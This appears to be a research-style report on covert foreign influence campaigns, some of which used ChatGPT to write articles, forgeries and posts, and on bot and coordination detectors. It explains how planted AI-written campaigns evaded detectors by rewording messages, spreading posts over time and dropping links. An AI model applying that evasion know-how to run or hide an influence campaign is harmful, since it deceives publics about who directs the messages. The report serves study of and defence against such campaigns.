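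In late August, X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 (0.1 per cent) had posted about American AI and energy policy. Many headlines merged the two figures, implying that 200,000 Chinese bots had been campaigning against data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details about who ran the farm, how it was tied to China, how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

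X wrote that it had "identified" the farm and that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, but it did not say how many of the 200,000 accounts it had closed, so "removal" slightly overstates what it reported. It also did not publish the posts. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) contrasts this with October 2022, when Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that it had connected to China and Iran. The researchers could then see that about 592,000 of some 706,000 tweets had received no likes. Nobody outside X can run that check on the data-centre accounts, so X's announcement is good evidence that a large farm existed but weak evidence of a Chinese government campaign against American data centres.

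#### Invented journalists

Fake journalists can reach a news outlet's existing followers instead of building their own following. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts in Iran whose users had invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and write emails offering them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million Facebook followers. These figures do not show how many people read the articles.

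The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. Category 1 means that a campaign stayed within one community on one platform, and Category 4 means that it reached the mainstream media. OpenAI could not identify the operators but thought they looked like a hired commercial firm, so the Iranian government's involvement remains unproved.

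Russians had tried something very similar in Africa. A ChatGPT user whose manager sent instructions in Russian wrote pieces praising Russia and attacking Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Many appeared on African news sites under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norwegian research records without finding him, and found his photograph on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. One Facebook Page that carried the user's posts had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. A Ghanaian site published one article with garbled sentences after somebody had removed the dashes, apparently so that it wouldn't read like a chatbot's.

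#### A front research centre in Latin America

In the other operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, Russian operators ran an organisation called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the case "Dark Clark" after her. The centre also hired real people in the region. OpenAI believes they did their research in good faith, without knowing they were working for Russians.

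Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI concluded the operators ran the centre because they used ChatGPT to discuss wages, hiring and firing there. They rarely asked it for propaganda and mostly used it to write reports to an unnamed superior. They also used it for some forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

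The forgeries were mainly meant to turn Latin Americans against Ukraine. In Ecuador, a fake recording appeared to show the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Peru, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Stories matching the claim appeared in the Peruvian press and then in Poland, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, and fed a quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

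OpenAI rated the operation a 5, the highest it has given any campaign it has disrupted. The rating calls for some caution, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their reports at face value. But the Bolivian denial and the Polish reaction show that the stories reached officials. OpenAI named no Russian agency as the sponsor. The operators asked ChatGPT about an organisation called Politology far more than about any other in Russia, and journalists have described it as a successor to Prigozhin's influence network. If the connection holds, the people who once had staff in St Petersburg pose as Americans later got Latin Americans to speak for them unknowingly.

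Two months earlier OpenAI had exposed a cheaper front, the International Burke Institute, which claimed an address in Israel and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One paper on migration was credited to an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) puts the operation at the low end of Category 3, with a small audience. The research centre in Latin America paid people to produce original work, which spread much more widely.

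### Campaigns bought from companies

Hiring a company gives a government skilled staff and a way to deny involvement. Russia's best-known example is Doppelganger, which began in 2022. Its operators copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and the *Guardian*, changed the web addresses slightly and filled the copies with invented articles against Ukraine. The research group EU DisinfoLab exposed the operation in September 2022. Meta, the European Union and the US Treasury then tied it to two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura. American prosecutors later alleged that the companies took direction from Russia's presidential administration.

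The copied newspapers had no readers, so bot accounts on X posted links to them and other bots pasted those posts under strangers' tweets. Analysts at the German foreign ministry counted more than 50,000 fake accounts that produced over a million German-language posts in a month, from December 2023 to January 2024. The average was about twenty posts per account, which suggests that the operators treated accounts as disposable. According to Axios, they produced some of the text with OpenAI's models, which they used to translate articles, write headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts.

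Governments used most of the tools available to them against the contractors. The EU and the United States sanctioned them, and in September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains. But a new domain costs a few dollars, and posts in the campaign's style were still appearing on X before Germany's election in February 2025.

Israel's case is smaller, and its sponsor is more disputed. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran fake accounts that posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. The accounts praised Israel's military and attacked the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, targeting people in the United States, Canada and Israel (Michigan Public, 2024). Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts, banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI found that STOIC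 had used OpenAI's models to invent the account holders and write their comments, which also appeared on X.

A few days after those disclosures, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had ordered the campaign, paid about $2 million for it, and mainly targeted American members of Congress, especially black Democrats. The ministry denied any involvement. The platforms' evidence established that STOIC ran the accounts, but the claim that the ministry paid rests on the newspaper's reporting from officials and documents. The evidence of government involvement is much weaker than for the Philippine campaign, which the Defense Department acknowledged, but much stronger than anything published about X's bot farm.

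Some companies seek out government clients. A ChatGPT user connected with Rybar, a pro-war Russian brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had the model translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, a supposedly investigative website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the sales pitch, so this may be another case of a contractor describing work it only hoped to do.

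The Rybar user had ChatGPT write seven short posts from one prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most-viewed post got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 from an account with 827. Because the texts came from one batch, the case is close to an experiment, and the accounts probably explain the difference in views. An established account is therefore likely worth far more to a buyer than additional well-written posts.

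Private clients buy the same services. OpenAI found people in Pakistan and Russian speakers elsewhere running a campaign in Argentina to defend Konstantin Rudnev, whom prosecutors accuse of leading a cult. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and they repeatedly complained under music posts by the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*. Argentine readers could not have told from these methods whether a government or a private client was paying.

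### What a rule about bots would have reached

If every targeted country had banned undisclosed automated accounts and enforced the ban perfectly, Doppelganger would have lost most of its traffic from X, but its copied newspaper sites would have stayed online. The bot farm on X would have disappeared, and so would the accounts posing as Filipinos, if X was right about how they worked. The Internet Research Agency would have lost some reposts but kept the accounts that Americans followed.

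The ban would not have covered Mia Clark's research centre, because its staff were real people doing a job, or the Iranian articles, because they went to editors by email. Spamouflage is a less clear case. Hundreds of staff posting by hand from a central script would comply with a rule about software, even if a program wrote the script.

These gaps matter more because the campaigns that a ban would miss seem to reach more people. OpenAI compared the operations it had exposed, about 30 in two and a half years. Those that placed stories in established news outlets generally reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The comparison covers only operations that used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI scored them itself. Still, it fits the Iranian case, where one set of operators tried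 both methods and the articles did better than the comments.

A ban on hiding government sponsorship would cover more of these campaigns, including the Pentagon's advertisements, but the evidence identifying the sponsor varies widely between campaigns.

| Campaign | Sponsor, on public evidence | Target public | Accounts and platforms | What software did | Exposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
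| US military personas | US military | Middle East, Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan | Well over 100, on Twitter and Meta's platforms | Made profile photos | Stanford and Graphika, 2022 | Accounts removed; Pentagon review; newer sites buy ads |
| Anti-Sinovac campaign | US military, through a contractor | Philippines, later Central Asia and Middle East | At least 300 on X | Ran accounts, in X's judgement | Reuters, 2024 | Ended 2021; X removed accounts in 2024 |
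| Spamouflage | People associated with Chinese law enforcement | US, UK, Australia, Japan, Taiwan, Chinese speakers | 7,704 on Facebook in 2023; over 50 platforms | Wrote some posts and images | Graphika, 2019; Meta, 2023 | Active in July 2026 |
| X's bot farm | Suspected Chinese operators | Americans, for the 200 data-centre accounts | About 200,000 on X, of which 200 on data centres | Ran accounts; details unpublished | X, August 2026 | X suspends violators; number unstated |
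| Internet Research Agency | Company financed by Prigozhin | US voters | 3,814 on Twitter, 470 on Facebook | Some reposting | Platforms and US investigators, 2017–2019 | Accounts removed; 2018 indictment |
| "Dark Clark" | Russian operators, agency unknown | Latin America | One front centre with a fake head; news and social media | Drafted reports and forgeries | OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT accounts banned |
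| Iran's fake journalists | Operators in Iran, perhaps hired | Readers of English-language news; English and Persian social media users | Seven bylines in about a dozen outlets, plus comment accounts | Polished articles; wrote pitches and comments | OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT accounts banned |
| Doppelganger | Russian presidential administration, through two firms | Germany, France, Ukraine, US | Over 50,000 on X in one month; copied news sites | Posted links and replies; translated text | EU DisinfoLab, 2022 | Sanctions and 32 domains seized; posts continued |
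| STOIC | Israeli ministry, by press report; it denies this | US, Canada, Israel | 510 on Facebook, 32 on Instagram; also X | Wrote comments and biographies | Meta and OpenAI, as Michigan Public reported in 2024 | Firm banned from Meta's platforms |

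## Detecting automated and coordinated accounts

An outside investigator of the dam campaign would see 600 public profiles and their posts, but not who logged in to them or from where. The investigator could score each account on how closely it resembles known bots, or look for similarities among the accounts that independent people would be unlikely to share. Neither approach can establish that a government runs the accounts.

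### How a bot score works

A bot detector is a program trained on thousands of accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. It first turns each account into a list of numbers. Some come from the profile, such as the account's age, its follower count and the number of digits in its username. Others come from the posts, such as their length, vocabulary, emojis and hour of publication. Botometer, a widely used detector, uses more than 1,000 such measurements, according to Ng.

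An account's timing and habits can also be measured. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents each account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, then compresses the string like a computer file. An account that only reposts produces RRRRRRRR, which shrinks much more than a person's varied mix of letters.

A statistical model combines the numbers for an account into a score between 0 and 1. BotHunter, a detector from Carley's research group, uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account posts more than 100 times a day, and classifies the account as a bot or a human. If 74 of 100 trees classify it as a bot, the score is roughly 0.74. Ng's detector, BotBuster, sends the username, description, account statistics and posts to separate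 models and takes a weighted average of their results, so it can score an account even when some of the data are missing. It automatically counts verified accounts as human, which made more sense before X began selling verification to subscribers.

Ng found that "bot" was the word in profile descriptions that mattered most to a later version of BotBuster. A weather bot that openly describes itself as one is therefore easy to find, but country A's government would not put that word in the profile of an invented engineer.

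Users of a bot detector must choose a cut-off, the score at which an account counts as a bot. A high cut-off misses more bots, and a low one mislabels more people as bots. Researchers using BotHunter have chosen cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.8, so their bot counts are not directly comparable. To inform this choice, Ng followed 5,000 Twitter accounts daily for 150 days from September 2020 and recorded how often each account's label changed between "bot" and "human" as more of its tweets came in. With a cut-off of 0.75, about 13% of the accounts changed labels. Ng recommends a cut-off of 0.70 for BotHunter, and at least ten days of tweets or 20 tweets per account. The experiment measured how stable the labels were but did not test whether they were correct.

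### What a flag is worth

The chance that an account is a bot depends on its score and on how common bots are among the accounts the investigator is checking, so a score of 0.70 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance.

Suppose 10,000 accounts post about the dam and 1,000 of them are bots. The detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people. It therefore flags 900 bots and 450 people, 1,350 accounts in all, of which 67% are bots. If only 100 of the 10,000 accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 90 bots and 495 people, and just 15% of the flagged accounts would be bots. In general, if b is the share of accounts that are bots, h the share of bots that the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots is

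hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

A stricter cut-off makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more bots. Suppose it lowers the share of bots flagged to 60% and the share of people flagged to 1%, and that there are again 1,000 bots, alongside 9,000 people. The detector now flags 600 bots and 90 people, so 87% of its flags are correct, but it misses 400 bots. A platform that suspends every flagged account has good reason to be strict, because each wrong flag silences a person. A researcher who only wants a rough count of bots can tolerate more wrong flags, provided that the error rates are known.

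State-run accounts are even rarer. If a government runs 1% of the 1,000 bots, there are ten of them, and the detector catches about nine. Those nine are among 1,350 flagged accounts, and most of the others are ordinary spam, harmless automation or people. Reporting all 1,350 as foreign government bots would be wrong for more than 99% of them.

Real detectors often do worse than the one in this example. In one test of BotBuster, Ng found that it correctly flagged 13.0% of accounts as bots, wrongly flagged 13.3%, and missed bots that made up another 12.3%. About half of the accounts it flagged were therefore people, and it missed nearly half of the bots. Ng describes the test sample as half bots, but these figures imply a quarter, so they are best treated as rough. BotHunter was correct about 98% of the time on the data its developers used to build it, but only 63.61% of the time on average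 across 11 datasets in Ng's comparison.

Language also makes detection harder when the target is a foreign public. Most detectors were trained on English posts, and the dam accounts write in B's language. Ng built a version of BotBuster for Chinese, Russian and Arabic with an average accuracy of 82.79%. However, it was trained on English tweets put into those languages by Google Translate, which may not read much like what Russians or Egyptians write.

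### The balloon study

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States and that Washington called a spy balloon and Beijing a weather balloon. Ng and Carley (2023), in *Deflating the Chinese balloon*, collected 1,192,445 English-language tweets containing #chineseballoon or #weatherballoon, posted by 121,048 users between 31 January and 22 February. They scored the users with BotHunter, counted those who scored 0.70 or more as bots, and grouped all the users by the location they gave on Twitter.

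| Declared location | Users | Flagged as bots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75,036 | 26,439 | 35.24% |
| China | 8,323 | 5,328 | 64.02% |
| Elsewhere | 37,689 | 15,998 | 42.45% |
| All users | 121,048 | 47,765 | 39.5% |

Ng and Carley report an average bot share of 47.30%. This is close to the unweighted average of the three regional shares, which counts a group of 8,323 users as heavily as one of 75,036. Pooling the users from all three regions gives a share of 39.5%, shown in the last row.

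In its breakdown by type of bot, the article also swaps the two groups' percentages for "general" bots, which neither mainly post news nor link separate communities. The correct figures are 31.97% of the American group (23,992 of 75,036) and 38.39% of the group from elsewhere. Ng and Carley's preprint of *Deflating the Chinese Balloon* (2024) has the same error. The totals in the table above are unaffected.

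Even 39.5% is far higher than the usual estimates. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) cites a range of 9% to 15% of social media accounts, and *Bots in the US-China Balloon Discourse* (Ng, 2024) puts the share in general discussion at about 20%. Political arguments may well attract more bots, but Ng and Carley acknowledge that BotHunter can mistake very active people for bots, and a story that produced so many jokes probably drew many such people. The data also contain only about ten tweets per user on average, half the 20 that Ng recommends for a stable label.

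The Chinese figure is the least certain. China blocks Twitter, the study covered only English, and users can claim to be anywhere. Some gave China as their location for fun, including one whose profile showed a balloon "just floating around in cyberspace before being shot down". So 64.02% is the share of accounts flagged among English-language users who said they were in China, few of whom may live there.

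Bots that claimed to be American discussed where the balloon was and whether it was spying, while those that claimed to be Chinese discussed war, sanctions and cyber warfare. The Chinese group's general bots had the highest average score for connections to well-connected users, which Ng and Carley interpret as greater influence. But the scores varied so much within each group that a few prominent accounts could have produced the difference.

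Ng and Carley suggest that the regional differences could be signs of state-sponsored bots, but say they did not investigate state manipulation. Their data could not distinguish a government's bots from an advertiser's. The study supports the claim that a large share of the accounts discussing the balloon behaved like bots by BotHunter's standard, but it does not estimate how many worked for China or the United States.

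### Looking for accounts that act together

Scoring accounts one at a time fails when each looks normal. Any one of the 600 dam accounts might pass as an enthusiastic citizen of B, and an account that a clerk runs by hand may score as human because a human runs it. The similarities among accounts are harder to hide, so researchers increasingly look for coordination.

Shared links are a common clue to coordination. If two accounts have each posted ten links, and eight are the same, their cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap, is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.8. Researchers usually give rare links more weight, since two strangers may easily share the same front-page story but seldom the same obscure article. They then connect similar accounts in a network and keep those linked to many other well-connected accounts.

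Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, applied this method to tweets about the 2024 US presidential election. Starting from a network of about 2,000 accounts active in May, they kept only the most central 1% and ended up with 34 suspects. Fifteen of these had the same sentence in their profiles, including the misspelling "clik". The network promoted six mock news sites, four of which carried identical content. In earlier tests on campaigns that investigators had already verified, more than 99% of the accounts flagged with a strict cut-off belonged to a campaign, though a cut-off this strict must miss many others. By late October 2024, X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts and restricted two more. Minici and colleagues did not identify who ran the accounts.

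Similar wording can also reveal coordination. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) used a language model to represent the meaning of posts as numbers, and linked accounts that had posted almost the same thing within a day. By combining this method with one based on shared links, they flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 on Telegram and 25 on Facebook, no more than 1.5% of the accounts they studied on each platform. The two methods rarely flagged the same accounts, so using only one would have missed most of what the other found.

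On Facebook, all 16 accounts that Cinus and colleagues flagged for similar wording belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network that openly runs them and posts the same things on each. Fans and activists can look just as suspicious. If opponents of the dam agree to post the same slogan and link at noon on Saturday, their accounts will match on text, timing and links, though each belongs to a real resident of B acting in the open. Cinus and colleagues note that legitimate social movements coordinate too. The methods measure coordination, so an investigator still has to find out whether the accounts misrepresent who runs them.

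Timing can also mislead because some people repost quickly. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) studied 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly news and commentary on wars. One in ten forwards between channels came within about two minutes of the original message. A detector that treated every fast repost as a sign of coordination would flag many channels that were just following the news.

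#### Coordination on a large scale

The largest recent study, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), suggests that most crude coordination isn't political. It started from all the posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026, and picked out about a million accounts that in fact wrote mostly in Chinese. It counted a wording as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times, and an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts used such wordings.

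Before comparing posts, the researchers removed emojis, links, spaces and the names of mentioned users. The most common wording then accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before the clean-up. Spammers evidently know that platforms look for identical text.

The rule caught 734,173 accounts, which had posted about 495 million times. Half were active for less than two days, and each account was typically created 8.9 seconds after the one before. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.79% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending an account, so the difference in suspension rates is good evidence for the rule but doesn't measure its accuracy.

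Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims, though that is still about 188,000 posts. The rest were mostly get-rich-quick offers, good wishes, small talk and meaningless strings of words. Because a state can hide its messages in filler, as Spamouflage did, Ichikawa and colleagues also looked for flooding, in which accounts bury a subject under irrelevant posts. Coordinated posting surged in November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, but only three of the 207,534 coordinated posts they searched contained words related to the attack. The surge better matched a change in how X paid users for engagement. The researchers examined only this one political event and excluded accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, the kind that an operation aimed at Japanese voters would presumably use.

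The same rule flagged 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts in one month, compared with 63.0% of Chinese-language accounts. Covert networks are very unlikely to run a tenth of Japanese-language accounts. Some of the flagged accounts may just post stock greetings or the ready-made messages that games and competitions supply.

### What AI-written accounts change

Many coordination detectors look for accounts that repeat the same words, links or posting times. Language models make that repetition unnecessary. Detectors are hard to test on campaigns that use these models, because researchers seldom know for certain which accounts in real data belong to a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore generated campaigns with a language model and added them to their Telegram data, so they knew which accounts belonged to them.

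Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the planted campaigns reworded their messages, spread them out in time or left out the links. A detector that compares meaning across languages did better, finding loud campaigns even when the messages were translations of one another, but it missed quiet ones.

Real AI campaigns have not always been this careful. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) compared four detectors on the network of 1,140 ChatGPT-driven scam bots mentioned earlier and on 32 older influence operations that Twitter had identified. They scored each detector by F1, a 0-to-1 measure that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of campaign accounts it catches.

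| What the detector looks for | ChatGPT botnet | 32 influence operations (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts of the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| The same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Changes in an account's behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The AI-written botnet was much easier to detect than the older influence operations. Its operators used ChatGPT to vary the wording of posts, but they did not hide that the accounts reposted one another and were active at different hours from ordinary users. The older operations used a wider range of tactics, and some employed people. Detection based on reposts scored 0.99 on one Chinese campaign and zero on another.

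Ariyarathne and colleagues propose the new method in the last row of the table. It divides an account's history into sessions and measures how much its behaviour changes from one session to the next. People change moderately. Some bots hardly change, while others change abruptly, perhaps because somebody has bought them for a new purpose. Accounts in the same operation also tend to change in similar ways.

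These tests make every method look better than it would in practice, because half of the accounts in each test were part of a campaign. Even so, about a third of the accounts that the timing detector flagged in the influence operations were ordinary users. That proportion would be far higher on a real platform, where campaign accounts are a tiny minority.

Researchers report excellent results for detectors built specifically for AI-driven bots. Wang and colleagues' detector combines profile data and the compressed strings of letters with software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It reached accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two datasets. One dataset is built around the same ChatGPT botnet, and the other comes from a simulation. BotHunter also scored about 98% on the data its developers built it with but fell to 63.61% elsewhere, so detectors need to be tested on botnets that were not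 in their development data. Wang and colleagues treat the estimates of AI authorship as a supporting clue because a well-chosen prompt can fool the software.

AI-generated text is a poor sign of a campaign when ordinary people use the same tools. Cinus and colleagues found that, before the 2024 election, coordinated accounts posted more AI-generated text than other accounts on Telegram but less on Facebook.

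Autonomous agents may bring back some of the old patterns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents built on language models reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns even when no human directs them. If so, a detector could find them by tracking which accounts amplify which others, regardless of what they post. An operator could tell the agents to ignore one another to avoid detection, but the campaign would then lose much of the amplification it exists to provide.

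Detectors can compare the meanings of posts to counter rewording, but this makes them more likely to mistake fans and activists for a coordinated campaign. People who agree about a war or a dam say similar things in different words, and so does a careful AI campaign. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested the method on real channels, its false alarms were spread unevenly across political perspectives. A platform that relied on it to remove foreign propaganda during a crisis could silence one side's genuine supporters more than the other's.

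## Separating influence campaigns from marketing bots, news bots and open diplomacy

Even a detector that never mistook a person for a bot would flag many harmless accounts. Shops schedule advertisements, newsrooms post new articles automatically, and weather services send storm warnings by script. An embassy press officer may load a week's posts into a scheduling program. Country A's office could have run the 600 dam accounts with much the same software.

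Coordination is also common among honest accounts. *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots* (Ng and Carley, 2025) describes the Australian network 7News, whose main account posts global news that regional accounts such as @7NewsBrisbane repost in sync. All of these accounts openly carry the network's name. Ng and Carley warn that if a platform simply acted on its detector's results, it could remove legitimate bots and leave malicious networks running.

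### How the balloon study picked out news bots

In their study of tweets about the Chinese balloon, Ng and Carley tried to separate news bots from other bots. Among the accounts that BotHunter had flagged as bots, they counted any with "news" in its username, display name or description as a news bot. They then used a classifier to judge whether each of the remaining bots' tweets read like a headline, and if 90% of an account's tweets did, they counted it as a news bot too.

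The researchers trained the classifier on 100,000 headlines published between 2010 and 2020 and 100,000 tweets by 3,298 people, including politicians, celebrities, themselves and their friends. It distinguished headlines from other text with 92.3% accuracy.

The two rules together identified 3,707 news bots, about 3% of all accounts in the study. In their discussion, Ng and Carley give 3% as the share of bots that were news bots, but by their counts it was nearly 8%.

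The 90% threshold is easier to meet than it looks. By Ng and Carley's counts, these accounts posted 7,382 tweets, or about two each. If the classifier saw only those tweets, an account could qualify with a single tweet that happened to read like a headline.

Ng and Carley inferred from the news bots' neutral average tone that they were not actively trying to manipulate opinion. But strong views in opposite directions can average out to neutral, and the same study found that news bots used exciting language more than other types of bot did. One tweet from a news bot that gave its location as China speculated that the United States was using the balloon as an "excuse" to escalate tensions with Beijing. Another raised the possibility of a bioweapon.

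A neutral tone can also serve a political purpose, because whoever runs the account chooses the stories. News bots presented as American focused on surveillance, while those presented as Chinese focused on comments from the Biden administration.

The method cannot reveal who owns an account. The New Arab's *Thought Russia was bad?*, an opinion article, describes SaudiNews50, a widely followed Twitter account that looked like a news outlet but was a project of the marketing company Smaat. If BotHunter had flagged it as automated, the method would have classified it as a news bot from its name alone. The method could also have classified the Internet Research Agency's invented local newspapers as news bots because of their headlines. The classifier will put an independent aggregator and a covert state outlet in the same category if they post the same headlines in the same tone.

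### Fifteen personas

Ng and Carley's later article divides bots more finely, into fifteen "personas" drawn from earlier research. Seven describe how an account behaves and eight describe what it posts. Ng and Carley found both useful and harmful examples of nearly every persona.

| Persona | What marks it | Useful example | Harmful example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Emotional appeals meant to change views | Winning people over to vaccination | Turning people against vaccination |
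| Amplifier | Constant reposting | Spreading official news in a crisis | Inflating a candidate's popularity |
| Cyborg | Switches between human-like and bot-like activity | Easing a social media manager's workload | Triggering activism |
| Bridging | Links separate groups | Gathering commentary from several parties | Spreading political manipulation between groups |
| Repeater | Near-identical posts | Advertising a product | Repeating divisive narratives |
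| Self-declared | The word "bot" in the profile | Creative and practical accounts | None given |
| Synchronised | Acts in step with other bots | Sending news to regional accounts | Influence campaigns |
| Chaos | Sows discord | Organising earthquake reports | Polarising opinion |
| Announcer | Regular or templated notices | Earthquake alerts | Broadcasting propaganda |
| Content generation | Mostly original posts | Disaster warnings | Racial hatred |
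| Information correction | Corrects other posts | Preventing vandalism on Wikipedia | Replacing true information with false |
| Genre-specific | One topic | Building a brand | Recruiting extremists |
| Conversational | Talks with users | Comforting the bereaved | Reinforcing stereotypes |
| Engagement generation | Provokes reactions | Humour | Making spreaders of disinformation look popular |
| News | Headlines | Delivering news | Spreading fake news |

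Ng and Carley applied their rules for recognising personas to about 1.08 million tweets about Covid vaccines from December 2020. They published examples but no error rates, and some of the examples could well be people. One account they labelled a "bridging bot" is presented as a molecular biologist and replies to other users about vaccine research.

Ng and Carley conclude that policy should depend on how people use bots, not on whether they use them. A society might ban an amplifier bot that spreads inaccurate information but welcome one that tells people where to find clean water after a hurricane. The use of an account can also change. Ng and Carley cite bots that promoted restaurants before calling for violence during the conflict over Kashmir in 2021.

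Their measure of good use is harder to accept. It counts positive emotions and community-building as signs of a good bot, and negative emotions and links to disinformation as signs of a bad one. The dam accounts would pass easily because they are cheerful and support one another, and the embassy's claim may be true. An account that reported a real massacre in angry language would score worse.

The examples also show that whether a use counts as harmful depends heavily on who is judging. Product advertising is listed as a useful activity for repeater bots, but digital marketing for online shops is listed as a harmful one for content-generation bots. Publicising the location of protests is listed as a harmful use of announcer bots, and many governments facing protests would agree.

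### Five questions

Other researchers look at purpose and disguise. Gorwa and Guilbeault regard a bot's use as arguably the most important consideration for policy, and ask whether its purpose is political or commercial. They also ask whether an account identifies itself as a bot or impersonates a person. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, argue that the worst deception may concern who is directing the messages, since an audience can be misled about that even when every poster is a real person. Combining these ideas with the features of the documented campaigns gives five questions:

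- **Who pays?** A shop, a publisher, a hobbyist and a government can all use the same software.
- **Can the audience see who pays?** A label that reads "automated account" doesn't answer this, because it discloses the software and not the sponsor.
- **Is the audience in another country?** The language of the posts, the hashtags and the people they tag usually give some indication.
- **Does someone fake the popularity?** Paid or invented accounts may pose as independent supporters.
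- **Is the aim political?** A government may want to sell holidays, or it may want to change another country's policy.

None of the questions concerns whether the message is true or whether decent people might agree with it. A test based on opinions would have flagged the many Americans who already shared the worries about data centres that the suspected Chinese accounts posted.

The questions separate four accounts that a bot detector might score alike.

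| Case | Who pays | Disclosed? | Foreign audience? | Faked popularity? | Political aim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's promotional bot at home | The shop | Yes | No | No | No | Marketing |
| Headline bot | Often unclear | Often not | Possibly | No | Depends on who chooses the stories | News, unless a hidden sponsor emerges |
| Labelled embassy account with scheduled posts | Government A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Public diplomacy |
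| Unlabelled accounts that repost the embassy abroad | Government A, if evidence shows it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covert amplification |

The embassy and the unlabelled accounts have the same sponsor, audience and aim, and differ only in disclosure and faked popularity. A rule meant to stop the fake accounts without restricting diplomacy therefore has to focus on those two differences. If citizens of B repost the embassy's messages because they like the dam, the popularity is real, however often they do it.

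If the shop's owner also bought 500 fake customers to praise the shop, that would be consumer deception, but no government would be involved. The headline bot is harder to judge because the answer depends almost entirely on who sponsors it, and the sponsor may not be visible.

A campaign can also matter without meeting every condition. The Pentagon advertised its newer websites to foreign readers and apparently didn't use bots. Conversely, a tourist board that secretly used bots posing as foreign admirers of its beaches would meet every condition except the political aim. It would meet that condition too if another country claimed the territory where the beaches were.

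### Smaat, a marketing firm with government clients

In December 2019, Twitter announced that it had suspended a network of more than 88,000 accounts. Its *New disclosures to our archive of state-backed information operations* attributed the network's core to a state-backed operation originating in Saudi Arabia. DW reported that the company behind the accounts was Smaat, which managed social media for many Saudi government departments.

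According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia*, Smaat's website also listed Coca-Cola, Toyota and Dunkin' Donuts as clients. When Dunkin' Donuts advertised cheap coffee with a four-finger gesture that the Muslim Brotherhood also used, Smaat's accounts defended the chain in tweets made to look like ordinary people's opinions.

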